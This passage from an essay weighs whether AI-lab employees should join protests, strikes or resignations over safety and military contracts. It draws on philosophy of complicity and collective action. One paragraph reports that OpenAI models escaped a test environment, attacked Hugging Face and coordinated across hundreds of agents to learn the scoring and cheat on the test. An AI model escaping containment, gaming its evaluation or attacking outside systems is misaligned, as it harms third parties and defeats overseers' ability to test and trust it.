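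Two confederates' refusals raised the rate of defiance from 35% to 90%. They showed the participant that a person could stop, that others found the shocks wrong, and that the experimenter did nothing to those who quit. They gave the participant no new facts about the victim. Many participants who obeyed in the baseline presumably had the same misgivings but didn't act on them, as Kuran would expect.

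Milgram's experiment doesn't establish that people who follow rebels judge well, because refusing his task was the right choice and he never tested whether participants would also follow two confederates who refused something harmless. His participants risked far less than an engineer with a visa and unvested shares. The psychologist Gina Perry also later found in his archive that many had doubted the shocks were real. An employee who feels relief when two colleagues walk out has learned that refusing is possible, but still has to ask whether those colleagues are right.

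### Jacob Coxon's resignation

By September 2026, staff at AI companies had new reasons to worry. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Outside investigators invited by OpenAI found that about 1,200 AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. About 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and to cheat on it. Employees' joint call for a slowdown came later that month.

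Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that on 8 September Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. Hours later Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself, and that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private.

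Coxon called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of the race, but he didn't call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He thought private companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone. In posts translated at length in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He also asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He didn't set a date or draft a letter, so anyone who wanted to follow him had to work out what to do.

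Coxon's colleagues answered the same night. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. According to Axios, he wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI more capable than any human) and was "not clearly on track" to get one. In a later post, reproduced in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), he said he thought the risk from present models was low. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research lead, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Their colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

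Within days, Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. A *New York Times* story carried by The Irish Times includes both statements and describes employees at several companies organising at private dinners and in encrypted chats, and pressing executives for a pause. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments, and encouraged those who stayed to consider how to use their leverage.

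Anthropic replied that it had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and that it built models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. OpenAI pointed to an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called for stronger safeguards and possibly a coordinated slowdown. According to *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026), OpenAI also said it had already slowed parts of its model development and paused some training over safety concerns. Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

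On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to improve models more slowly, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed the same day. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access and the right to publish their findings. The slowdown would depend on agreements among companies and then governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) calls the evaluators' access a serious measure that no other laboratory had taken, but objects that letting outsiders check the company's work is not the same as slowing down. Amodei could make the usual argument about less careful rivals, but Coxon had resigned over that reasoning.

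### New evidence or an open secret?

Coxon's colleagues had already been saying in private most of what they said in public. One Anthropic employee wrote in a company chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Clark can't have copied Coxon, since he posted first. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe. In the group's December 2024 survey, the median answer to a similar question was 10%, although only about a tenth of the people contacted replied. Connor Leahy, who campaigns for AI regulation, told the *Times* that researchers had kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist. This is Kuran's pattern, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called it a preference cascade, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

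The public's reaction needs a different explanation. Lichtenberg notes that more than 100 million people viewed Coxon's post within days, while a nearly identical message from Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon benefited from what Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible the more they hear it. True and false claims can both spread this way, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him over Leike or to doubt him.

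Even if the fear was sincere and widely shared before September, a sceptic can ask where it came from. The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026) argues that Coxon probably picked it up from somebody else, and that the number of frightened experts then becomes "its own kind of evidence". Kuran's account doesn't rule this out, because a belief that people hid for years could still have spread by copying before they hid it. Researchers who fear AI may also be more likely to take jobs in AI safety, which would raise the number of worried specialists however large the danger was. SMARTmania notes a similar problem with interviews of twelve current and former laboratory employees published by the non-profit Palisade Research. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented.

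Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, so he is well placed to know whether it has a plan for superintelligence, and he said that it had none while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. On that narrow point, his post is better evidence than dozens of expressions of support. His figure of 10% is a personal estimate. Coxon's thread contained no new incident, and he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was concerned about what the pressure to race would lead to. An employee deciding that week whether to support a slowdown could learn more from the details of the Hugging Face attack than from counting the colleagues who had posted.

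People who agreed about the danger also disagreed about what to do. Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, but says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. According to paddo, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Yet Amodei's essay ruled out a halt to training. If an engineer joins a research strike because Hubinger shares her fears, she is treating his view of the risk as support for a tactic he didn't propose.

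### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

Support from nearly all colleagues can be weaker evidence than three refusals. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned to the company within a week.

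Employees had reasons to sign that were unrelated to whether the board was right. Investors were preparing to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended the sale. Business Insider reported the following month that some employees had felt pressure from colleagues to sign, and that few wanted to work for Microsoft. As more employees signed, those who hadn't also became easier to notice.

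Suppose that under such pressure an employee would sign with probability 0.95 if the complaint were justified and 0.90 if it weren't. By the earlier arithmetic, ten independent signatures would raise a prior of 20% to only 30%, a smaller increase than a single protester produced in the first example. The actual signatures were also not independent, because people could see the total rising.

None of this makes the signers insincere. They objected that the board had produced no written evidence for its allegations, and they could all see that it had given staff no details. But most of them knew almost nothing about whether Altman had misled the board, so the 700 signatures could not have settled that question. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the affair and, according to OpenAI's summary, found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required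 his removal.

Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising its valuation. He still holds shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes it less likely that he was exaggerating AI's dangers to make the company's products sound powerful, as critics often accuse AI companies of doing. But people can give up money for a mistaken belief, so his sacrifice is better evidence that he is sincere than that the danger is real.

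### What a joiner should check

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford held that the owner is guilty even if the ship arrives safely, because he had no right to believe it was safe on the evidence he had. An employee with unvested shares is at fault in the same way if they decide, without looking into it, that the protesters must be exaggerating. People who stay out have a duty to inquire, as do those who join.

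How much an employee should find out before joining depends on how serious the accusation is and whether the act is reversible. A short conversation may be enough before signing an internal request for an explanation. Before confirming a secret to a reporter, an employee should know first-hand that it is true, or have documents that establish it.

When secrecy prevents a full check, a joiner can still trace the claim to the people who saw the original evidence and find out how many there were. She can also compare it with whatever isn't secret, such as published safety reports and management's earlier promises. She should put a specific question to management and check whether the answer addresses it, although the Maven signers' experience shows that an official answer can be wrong. She shouldn't press a colleague to violate a security clearance. Even a yes or no can reveal something about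 a classified contract, and the colleague may rightly refuse to answer.

An engineer who still can't tell whether a model is dangerous can support a weaker claim. She may have good grounds to ask for an independent review without having good grounds to accuse her managers of recklessness. A company can reasonably object to an accusation made without proof. It has a weaker case for dismissing a request for review because staff lack proof if it has withheld the evidence from everyone who might check it.

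The joiner will often have to rely on a specialist. Goldman suggested that a layperson can judge experts by their arguments, credentials, interests and record, and by whether other experts agree. The specialist also has to be an expert on the point in dispute. The Observation Deck objects that Coxon is not an expert on critical infrastructure or bioweapons, two of the routes to catastrophe he named. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports that Marcus, an AI critic, considers Coxon's warning plausible but exaggerated in its timing, and thinks most insiders who fear extinction know little about the fields it would come from. An engineer can reasonably defer to Hubinger on the state of alignment research and, on whether a model broke out of its test environment, to a security specialist who has examined the logs. Neither has a record of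 successful predictions that would justify the same deference on the probability of human extinction.

A specialist with a conflict of interest may still be right, but their claim is weaker evidence if they would have made it whether or not it was true. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. The joiner has interests too, such as shares, a visa, a friendship with the initiator, or perhaps a wish to leave that a protest would make honourable. She can't remove these interests, but she can take the evidence she is free to share to someone who has none of them and ask for that person's opinion before giving her own.

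## Responsibility for what one's own work contributes

An engineer who has checked the evidence and concluded that her company is doing wrong may realize that her own work contributes to it. *Complicity* is responsibility for contributing to a wrong committed mainly by someone else. Avoiding complicity can be a reason to join a protest whether or not the protest succeeds. Someone might refuse to train a surveillance model because she wants no part in it, even if she expects the company to finish it without her.

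### Two accounts of complicity

The philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does whenever they intentionally take part in it. Pauer-Studer explains in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* that Kutz's account rests on participatory intentions, meaning each person's intention to do their part in a joint activity. If one friend buys the wine for a picnic and another buys the cheese, each can say "we had a picnic", though neither provided it alone. Kutz applies the same reasoning to wrongs, holding that members of a group answer for what they do together, "independently of the actual difference I make".

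Kutz imagines Miriam, a pacifist who works in a university laboratory on technology that will probably be used in weapons. The Defense Department pays for the research, but Miriam says she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, so she can't sincerely leave the project out when she describes what she is doing. Pauer-Studer objects that some people deceive themselves without any strain. She would instead ask whether a person's description of their job is coherent, given the aims and rules of the institution that employs them. Her main example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who prosecuted corruption in the concentration camps and could think of himself as an honest judge even though the law he served was the SS's own.

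Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue that complicity requires a causal contribution. It "consists in one person contributing to someone else's wrongdoing," they write in *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their 2013 book. People who plan and carry out a wrong together are principals rather than accomplices, and each bears full responsibility. People whose involvement has no causal effect fall short of complicity, even if they associate with wrongdoers. An accomplice needn't want the wrong to happen. According to *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, which applies their account to fertility medicine, it is enough to contribute willingly while knowing, or culpably failing to know, both that one is contributing and that something is wrong with what one contributes to.

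How much blame an accomplice deserves varies. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on how freely and knowingly the person acted. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but bears no responsibility for it, and so no blame. An engineer who helps build an oppressive system because she would otherwise lose her job, and perhaps her visa, has more choice than the teller but less than a colleague with savings. Badness is how serious the principal wrong is. Contribution depends on how central the person's part was, how close it was to the harm, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the person helped make the plan. An act is essential if the wrong could not realistically have happened without it. It is potentially essential if the wrong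 could have happened without it in some circumstances but not in others. For example, a second assassin is needed only if the first one misses.

### Three employees of one company

Suppose a company trains and releases a model that its own tests show it can't reliably control, and that doing so is wrong. One employee designed the pretraining run, another is a safety researcher who tested the model, and a third is an office engineer who keeps the building's network running.

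Under Kutz's principle, all three are accountable. The office engineer who says "I only fix the network" is in Miriam's position, because the company needs a network to train models. An organiser may welcome this, since it gives every employee a reason to join. But the principle alone doesn't show who has the strongest reason, and most people would find it strange to blame the office engineer as severely as the person who designed the run.

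Lepora and Goodin's formula does separate them. In the table, the badness of the wrong is 10 and each employee's responsibility is 0.8. All the numbers in the table are invented, and nobody could measure them in a real company.

| Employee | Contribution | Blame if they oppose the release | Blame if they share its purpose (2 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | 0.5 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
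| Safety researcher whose tests help to clear the release | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Office engineer | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.68 |

Wanting the release adds far more to the office engineer's blame than anything she does. The formula's term for shared purpose also leaves out badness, which is odd because it is surely worse to be keen on a catastrophe than on a nuisance. If the wrong were twice as bad, the researcher's blame for her work would double, but her blame for being keen on the wrong would stay the same.

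The safety researcher is the hardest of the three to judge, because her work may reduce the wrong rather than contribute to it. It does so if her tests lead the company to fix faults or delay the release. But if managers would have released the model whatever she found, and her report gives them a document to show regulators, she has helped them. She can ask what management has changed because of her team's results, and whether a bad result has ever stopped anything. Pauer-Studer's test also applies to her. An AI company is not the SS, but "I make the models safer" coherently describes her job only if the company lets safety findings affect what it does.

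### "Someone else will do it"

The pretraining researcher may answer that if she refuses, the company will give the work to somebody else. Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that another scientist would take the job. As Glover points out, a hired killer or a camp guard could say the same, and few people would accept it from them. Yet Glover thought the excuse very hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

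A common retort is to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. Glover rejects this retort with an argument from the philosopher David Lyons. A full description of the scientist's choice has to mention that an equally qualified replacement is waiting. If every scientist in exactly the same position accepted, the result would be no worse than if they had all refused and their replacements had stepped in. Leaving out the replacement makes the question easier to answer, but it can lead to terrible decisions. For example, a state that disarmed because it would be good if every state did so might be destroyed by one that hadn't.

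Glover looks for the answer in side effects. A scientist who refuses can do useful work instead, which the replacement might not have done. Refusing on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and the scientist can then campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job also affects the scientist. Someone who plans to hold the project back by working slowly has to deceive colleagues every day, and the habit may spread. But Glover concedes that these effects won't always be enough to justify refusing. A little-known scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by accepting. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover concludes that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but that acts often make a difference even when they seem not to.

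Other philosophers deny that a replacement would excuse anyone. *An ethical defense of safer supply*, an article about drug policy, describes an account of complicity under which a person who sells a murderer the gun is complicit even if the murderer could have bought one elsewhere, because the seller did provide it. Politicians who defend arms sales to oppressive regimes argue that the victims would be no better off without the sale. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument and argues that it will often fail to justify selling.

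Whether a researcher at an AI company is replaceable is partly a question of fact. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely calls researchers at the leading companies irreplaceable for now. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, recalls in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that he thought Google wouldn't care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but that losing about ten hard-to-replace people might change its mind. If he is right, the excuse that someone else would do the work is fairly accurate for most engineers and false for a few. Even when an ordinary engineer refuses, the company needs months to hire and train a replacement.

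How easily a company can replace someone also depends on what their colleagues do. If one researcher resigns, the company can give her work to a colleague, unless that colleague has refused too. "Someone else will do it" is therefore a much better argument against resigning alone than against joining a refusal that includes the likely replacements.

### George the chemist

Two years before Glover's paper, Bernard Williams described a case in which the replacement would be worse. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, and his wife's job strains the family, which includes small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. According to University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, when George says that he opposes such weapons,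 the older man replies that he isn't keen on them either, but that George's refusal won't make the job go away. If George declines, the post will go to someone who will pursue the research more zealously.

A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, seems bound to tell George to accept the job, since his family would gain and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) gives Williams's two objections to this advice. The first is that utilitarians hold people responsible for too much, including what others will do if they don't step in. The second is that utilitarians ask George to treat a conviction that has shaped his life as one more item to weigh against a salary, and a person who was always ready to do that could not have integrity.

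Glover can count George's self-disgust as a bad effect, and he thought that people who lose their self-respect find it harder to act morally. Williams thought this missed the point, because George would feel disgust only if he already believed that the work was wrong. A difficulty for the appeal to integrity is that the people whom the zealous chemist's weapons kill would have had reason to wish that George had cared less about his own part. An AI researcher who would be replaced by someone less careful is in George's position. Integrity may entitle her to refuse, but it doesn't show that her colleagues should refuse too, or that she should join them if they do, since George can decline the job without organising a protest.

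### When changing teams is enough

An employee who wants no part in a project can often leave it quietly by asking for a transfer. If a manager assigned her to it last week and she has built nothing, a transfer may be enough to avoid complicity, because she stops contributing before she has done any harm. Whether she should also help stop the project depends on other reasons, such as a general duty to prevent harm.

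The pretraining researcher can't end her contribution so easily by changing teams, because her work stays in the model. Lepora and Goodin count a contribution as weightier if it is hard to reverse. A person whose earlier work is still doing harm has a reason to help undo it, and if no one can do that alone, she has a reason to join others. Kutz would add that she still belongs to the group after a transfer. Her new team may have nothing to do with the wrong if it is one unusual contract, but if it is the company's main project, she is still taking part in it.

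Silence can also be a contribution. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first genome-edited babies. Several scientists in his "circle of trust" had known the basic facts but not reported him. *Making sense of it all* applies Lepora and Goodin's account to them and suggests that they may be partly to blame for the experiment itself, as well as for failing in a duty to report it. The argument is strongest if He Jiankui went ahead partly because he could count on their silence. A safety researcher who is the only person outside management to know that a model failed its tests is in a similar position. If she transfers without telling anyone, the people who might have objected never learn of the failure. Michael Davis's complicity theory of whistleblowing starts from the same idea.

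To avoid complicity, an employee has to do more than withdraw from the work if her earlier work is still causing harm that she could help to stop, or if the wrong depends on her silence. Even then, she doesn't have to join the particular action on offer. She could object openly on her own or take the matter to the board. But if those routes have failed and a sensible collective refusal is under way, she needs a good reason to stay out, such as a sacrifice that nobody could fairly ask her to make.

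A protest is also a collective action, so on Kutz's account, an employee who knowingly takes part in a disclosure that exposes customers' private data is accountable for the exposure, even if she only confirmed one page.

### Sofia Liguori's resignation

Liguori worked on electrical grids, which had about as little to do with weapons as anything at Google DeepMind, and she called it a "good" area of the company. While on maternity leave she watched the news from Gaza every day and considered not going back, HR NEWS reports. But she returned, spent another year organising in the union drive, and in February 2026 helped lead a demonstration outside the London office under banners such as "No AI in the kill chain". After the Pentagon contract in April and her solitary sick-out, she decided that petitions achieved too little and that staff should have stopped work together, and she left on 20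 October.

One of her reasons was about consequences. She no longer believed that the company's technology would do more good than harm, and she thought that racing to deploy AI agents in present conditions would be "a net evil", according to Biddle. Another was close to Williams's. Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026) quotes her letter in Italian. In it, she described a pressure at work to deny who she was or keep it for her private life, and wrote that no job was worth that. She also told an interviewer that she couldn't in good faith spread a message about AI benefiting humanity while her company was "complicit in a genocide". A United Nations commission of inquiry has accused Israel of genocide, which Israel strongly denies. Google rejects the premise that its technology is harming civilians.

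No published evidence connects her research on grids with any military use, so on Lepora and Goodin's account her direct contribution was close to nothing. Her remark about the message suggests that she also contributed indirectly. Work on clean energy improves a company's reputation, which helps it recruit people who would never apply to an arms manufacturer. Kutz's account fits her reasoning better, since she objected to what "our company" was doing and didn't claim to have made a difference to it.

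Both accounts require a wrong that the employee's work contributes to, and the evidence for one is uneven. HR NEWS notes that *Time* magazine reported in 2024 that Israel's defence ministry had its own entry point into Google's cloud, but found no evidence that anyone was using the cloud for targeting. A procurement document lists two state-owned arms makers among the bodies that must use Google or Amazon if they buy cloud services. Liguori said she knew "for sure" that Gemini had been used in war but had no full list of its uses. She acknowledged that many colleagues accept military work because they think the West must defend itself against Russia and China. If those colleagues are right and the company's safeguards are adequate, there is no wrong for employees to be complicit in.

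*Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) reports Google's statement that it follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, including compliance with its AI principles, and that it has channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Andreas Kirsch, who resigned from DeepMind earlier in October, doubted that its oversight could work. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that he told the BBC Google seemed to have no right to control or veto how the Pentagon used its AI, and little means of seeing that use. Liguori, who spoke despite a non-disparagement clause in her contract, told the BBC that people were afraid of retaliation.

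### Whether to quit or stay

Liguori tried staying before she left. Employees who worry about losing control of AI disagree about whether staying or leaving does more good, and their answers affect who will still be at the company when the next protest starts.

Defenders of staying often describe a careless company with perhaps ten employees who take the danger seriously. These employees could monitor how the company uses its own models, test the models for deception, and collect evidence that might one day convince outsiders. If they left, the company would replace them with people who cared less, or not replace them at all. This argument depends on whether management would in fact let a small group do something useful. Its defenders admit that the safeguards would have to use few resources and cause colleagues little trouble. Sceptics with experience of such companies reply that almost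 every useful safeguard makes someone's work harder, and that ten people in a thousand shouldn't expect more than about 1% of the computing power.

Turner's account is the most detailed test of that premise so far. He wrote 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules that would have let Google accept defensible military work, such as missile defence, while ruling out targeting without human control. He sent them to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed them to senior policy staff. They never gave him an assessment, and Google signed a contract without binding limits. Hassabis has said he wanted a seat at the table so that he could help decide safety questions when they came up. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner (2026) asks "What steering?" and argues that if insiders couldn't win one binding provision then, they are unlikely to win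 one later.

Some of Turner's own evidence points the other way. He persuaded Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, and the *New York Times* reported that Google employees' involvement made some officials more reluctant to rely on the company. Google also stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. Turner grants that Hassabis may have averted something worse. Nobody outside the negotiations can check this, which makes it convenient for any insider to believe that things would have been worse without them. Dean left Google by August, though he hasn't publicly connected his departure with the contract.

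Critics of staying say that safety staff do harm by being there. Their presence lets a reckless company tell recruits, customers and regulators that it has the risks under control. Their research can also improve the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model's behavior, came partly out of safety research and made chatbots much easier to sell. The critics assume that the company would find it harder to continue if these people left. OpenAI's history gives this assumption little support. Several prominent safety researchers left in 2024, some with public warnings, and the company kept releasing more powerful models. Critics could answer that too many of their colleagues stayed for the departures to have much effect.

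A third position is that the company as a whole is justified because, if somebody is going to build very powerful AI, it is better for careful people to build it first. Anthropic's leaders have long reasoned this way, and Hassabis has similarly defended military work by saying that Google must work with governments so that democratic values prevail. This is the older chemist's argument to George, applied to a firm. It holds only if the careful company stays careful under pressure, being ahead lets it restrain its rivals, and its participation in the race doesn't speed everyone up enough to cancel the benefit. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is evidence that a company can stay careful under pressure, but OpenAI's deal the next day is evidence that being ahead doesn't let it restrain its rivals. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought the race was defeating both companies'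 safety work, which bears on the third condition.

Even if all three are true, Lepora and Goodin would not consider the company's staff innocent. They developed their account with humanitarian work in mind, where aid workers may have to supply a warlord to feed the people he controls. Supplying him can be the right choice, but it still contributes to what he does, and they think it more honest to admit a lesser evil than to plead good intentions. An employee who admits it also has a reason to keep checking whether it is still the lesser evil. *Why I left Google DeepMind* adds that a company can often decline the worst uses without giving up the rest, so it may not have to choose between selling everything and leaving the field to others.

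The careers advice group 80,000 Hours surveyed people it regards as experts. Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* concludes that for some people such a job is the best way to do good, that some of these jobs may be extremely harmful, and that anyone who takes one has to be willing to leave. Likewise, an employee who stays in order to have influence has to be willing to join a protest in some circumstances. If she joins every petition, managers may stop listening to her, so she has a reason to be selective. But if she turns down every call because a more important one may come, she is no longer staying for the reason she gives. She could guard against this by writing down now what the company would have to do for her to join a refusal, and giving a copy to a colleague who will remind her.

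## Whether one more participant makes a difference

An employee may have decided what would make her join a strike and still think that joining would change nothing. Suppose 1,001 people work at her company and management will give in if at least 300 of them stop work. If 250 colleagues walk out, the strike fails whatever she does, and if 400 do, it succeeds without her. Her choice decides the outcome only if exactly 299 others strike, but if she strikes, she loses a month's pay whatever the outcome. If all her colleagues reason the same way, nobody strikes.

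### A small chance of a large effect

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), the philosopher Shelly Kagan replies that a small chance of being decisive can be reason enough. In his example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Buying one chicken will probably have no effect, but it has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the order for another crate. On average, each purchase therefore causes the death of one more chicken.

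The same calculation works for the strike. The employee has no idea how many of her 1,000 colleagues will join, so she treats every number from 0 to 1,000 as equally likely. The chance that exactly 299 join, in which case her joining would make the strike succeed, is 1 in 1,001. If a successful strike would make the company fix a flaw that would otherwise cost the public $50 million, her joining has an expected value of about $50,000. That is more than the $20,000 in pay she would lose. She can't call joining pointless, though she might still deny that she has to give up $20,000 to save strangers $50,000.

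Kagan rejects the simpler answer of crediting each of the 300 strikers with a three-hundredth of the result. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which five people together save 25 lives, although four of them would have been enough. If each could claim five of the lives, the fifth person would be right to join the rescue instead of saving someone else who will otherwise die, even though joining saves no one extra. An engineer who could spend the month repairing a dangerous system should likewise compare the repair with what her joining the strike would change, not with her share of the strikers' success.

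### When turnout is predictable

Kagan's argument depends on not knowing how many others will act. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, imagines a man called Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. One sale could therefore trigger 5,000 extra shirts, but a customer who knows Richard's figures can be almost certain that theirs won't. Budolfson concludes that the chance of being decisive depends mainly on how far the expected total is from the tipping point, and that people often know the two are far apart.

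Employees may know this too, for instance from a straw poll. In the table below, only the forecast changes, and the strike still needs 300 people and is still worth $50 million. In every row but the first, turnout follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50.

| Forecast for the other 1,000 staff | Chance that exactly 299 join | Expected value of joining |
|---|---|---|
| Every number equally likely | 1 in 1,001 | $50,000 |
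| About 300 | 1 in 125 | $399,000 |
| About 200 | 1 in 890 | $56,000 |
| About 100 | 1 in 345,000 | $145 |
| About 500 | 1 in 405,000 | $124 |

When a strike could easily succeed or fail, the case for joining is several times stronger than Kagan's method implies. There is almost no case for joining if the strike is hopeless or sure to succeed.

Strikes at AI companies are harder to predict than T-shirt sales. Richard has years of sales records, while no leading laboratory has been through a long stoppage. If the standard deviation is 100 instead of 50, the chance in the fourth row rises from 1 in 345,000 to more than 1 in 2,000, and joining is again worth more than the lost pay. Management may also respond at several levels of turnout. A hundred strikers might delay a release by a week even if they can't stop it. To be sure that joining is useless, an employee would therefore need evidence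 for a very precise forecast.

### Helping without being decisive

*Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes two kinds of case that the philosopher Julia Nefsky thinks are hard for expected-value arguments to handle. In the first, a person has a tiny chance of making a large difference, as in a strike to get a contract cancelled. In the second, a person can make only a tiny difference. A research strike meant to slow AI down is closer to the second kind, because if 100 absent researchers delay a model by a week, one more might add an hour or two.

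Nefsky argues that people can help bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, points out that many voters think their vote helps their candidate, though they don't expect it to decide the election. She believes they are right. On her account, an act can help as long as the outcome might still fail to happen because too few people act, and might still happen because enough do. If 340 people strike, each of them may have helped, even though the strike would have succeeded without any one of them. Someone who walks out after management has conceded hasn't helped, because by then the result no longer depends on how many people strike.

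Nefsky thinks that whether taking part is valuable depends on what it achieves. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) describes three walkers who meet two starving hikers near a vending machine. Granola bars cost $4 and the machine gives no change. One walker has $5, another has $10 and the third has a quarter. The quarter would add to the money in the machine but wouldn't buy any more food, so the third walker has little reason to put it in.

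She raises a similar difficulty for Christopher Kutz's idea of doing one's part in a joint project. Telling someone to do their part doesn't explain what use it would be. If the point is only to express solidarity, a banner might do that as well as a strike. Avoiding complicity may still give an employee a reason to refuse, but it doesn't show that refusing would help the strike.

Nefsky's appeal to helping doesn't fully avoid Budolfson's problem. She accepts that the reason to help is weaker when the outcome is almost settled, so she too would find little reason to join a strike that needs 300 people and will probably get 100. In *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) go further. They argue that any reason to contribute, whether it appeals to fairness, virtue or helping, should be stronger the more good the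 contribution can be expected to do, because otherwise we couldn't explain why people should spend more time helping to organise unions than arguing with hostile strangers on social media. An engineer with one free evening may therefore do more good by talking to undecided colleagues than by adding her name to a letter that management has already rejected.

Nefsky also thinks the duty to help is imperfect, meaning people must act often enough over time but needn't act on every occasion. This suits petitions, which an employee may see several times a year. It is harder to apply to strikes. If there is only one serious strike in an engineer's career, she can't make up for missing it by joining a later one.

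### Duties that nobody can carry out alone

Another approach starts with what the employees could do together. If 300 of them could stop a reckless training run, perhaps they have a duty to stop it, even though no single employee does. One objection is that only a person or group that can make decisions can have a duty. A company's board or a union can make decisions, but 300 people who only share an employer have no way to make them as a group, so it is unclear who would be failing in the duty if the run went ahead.

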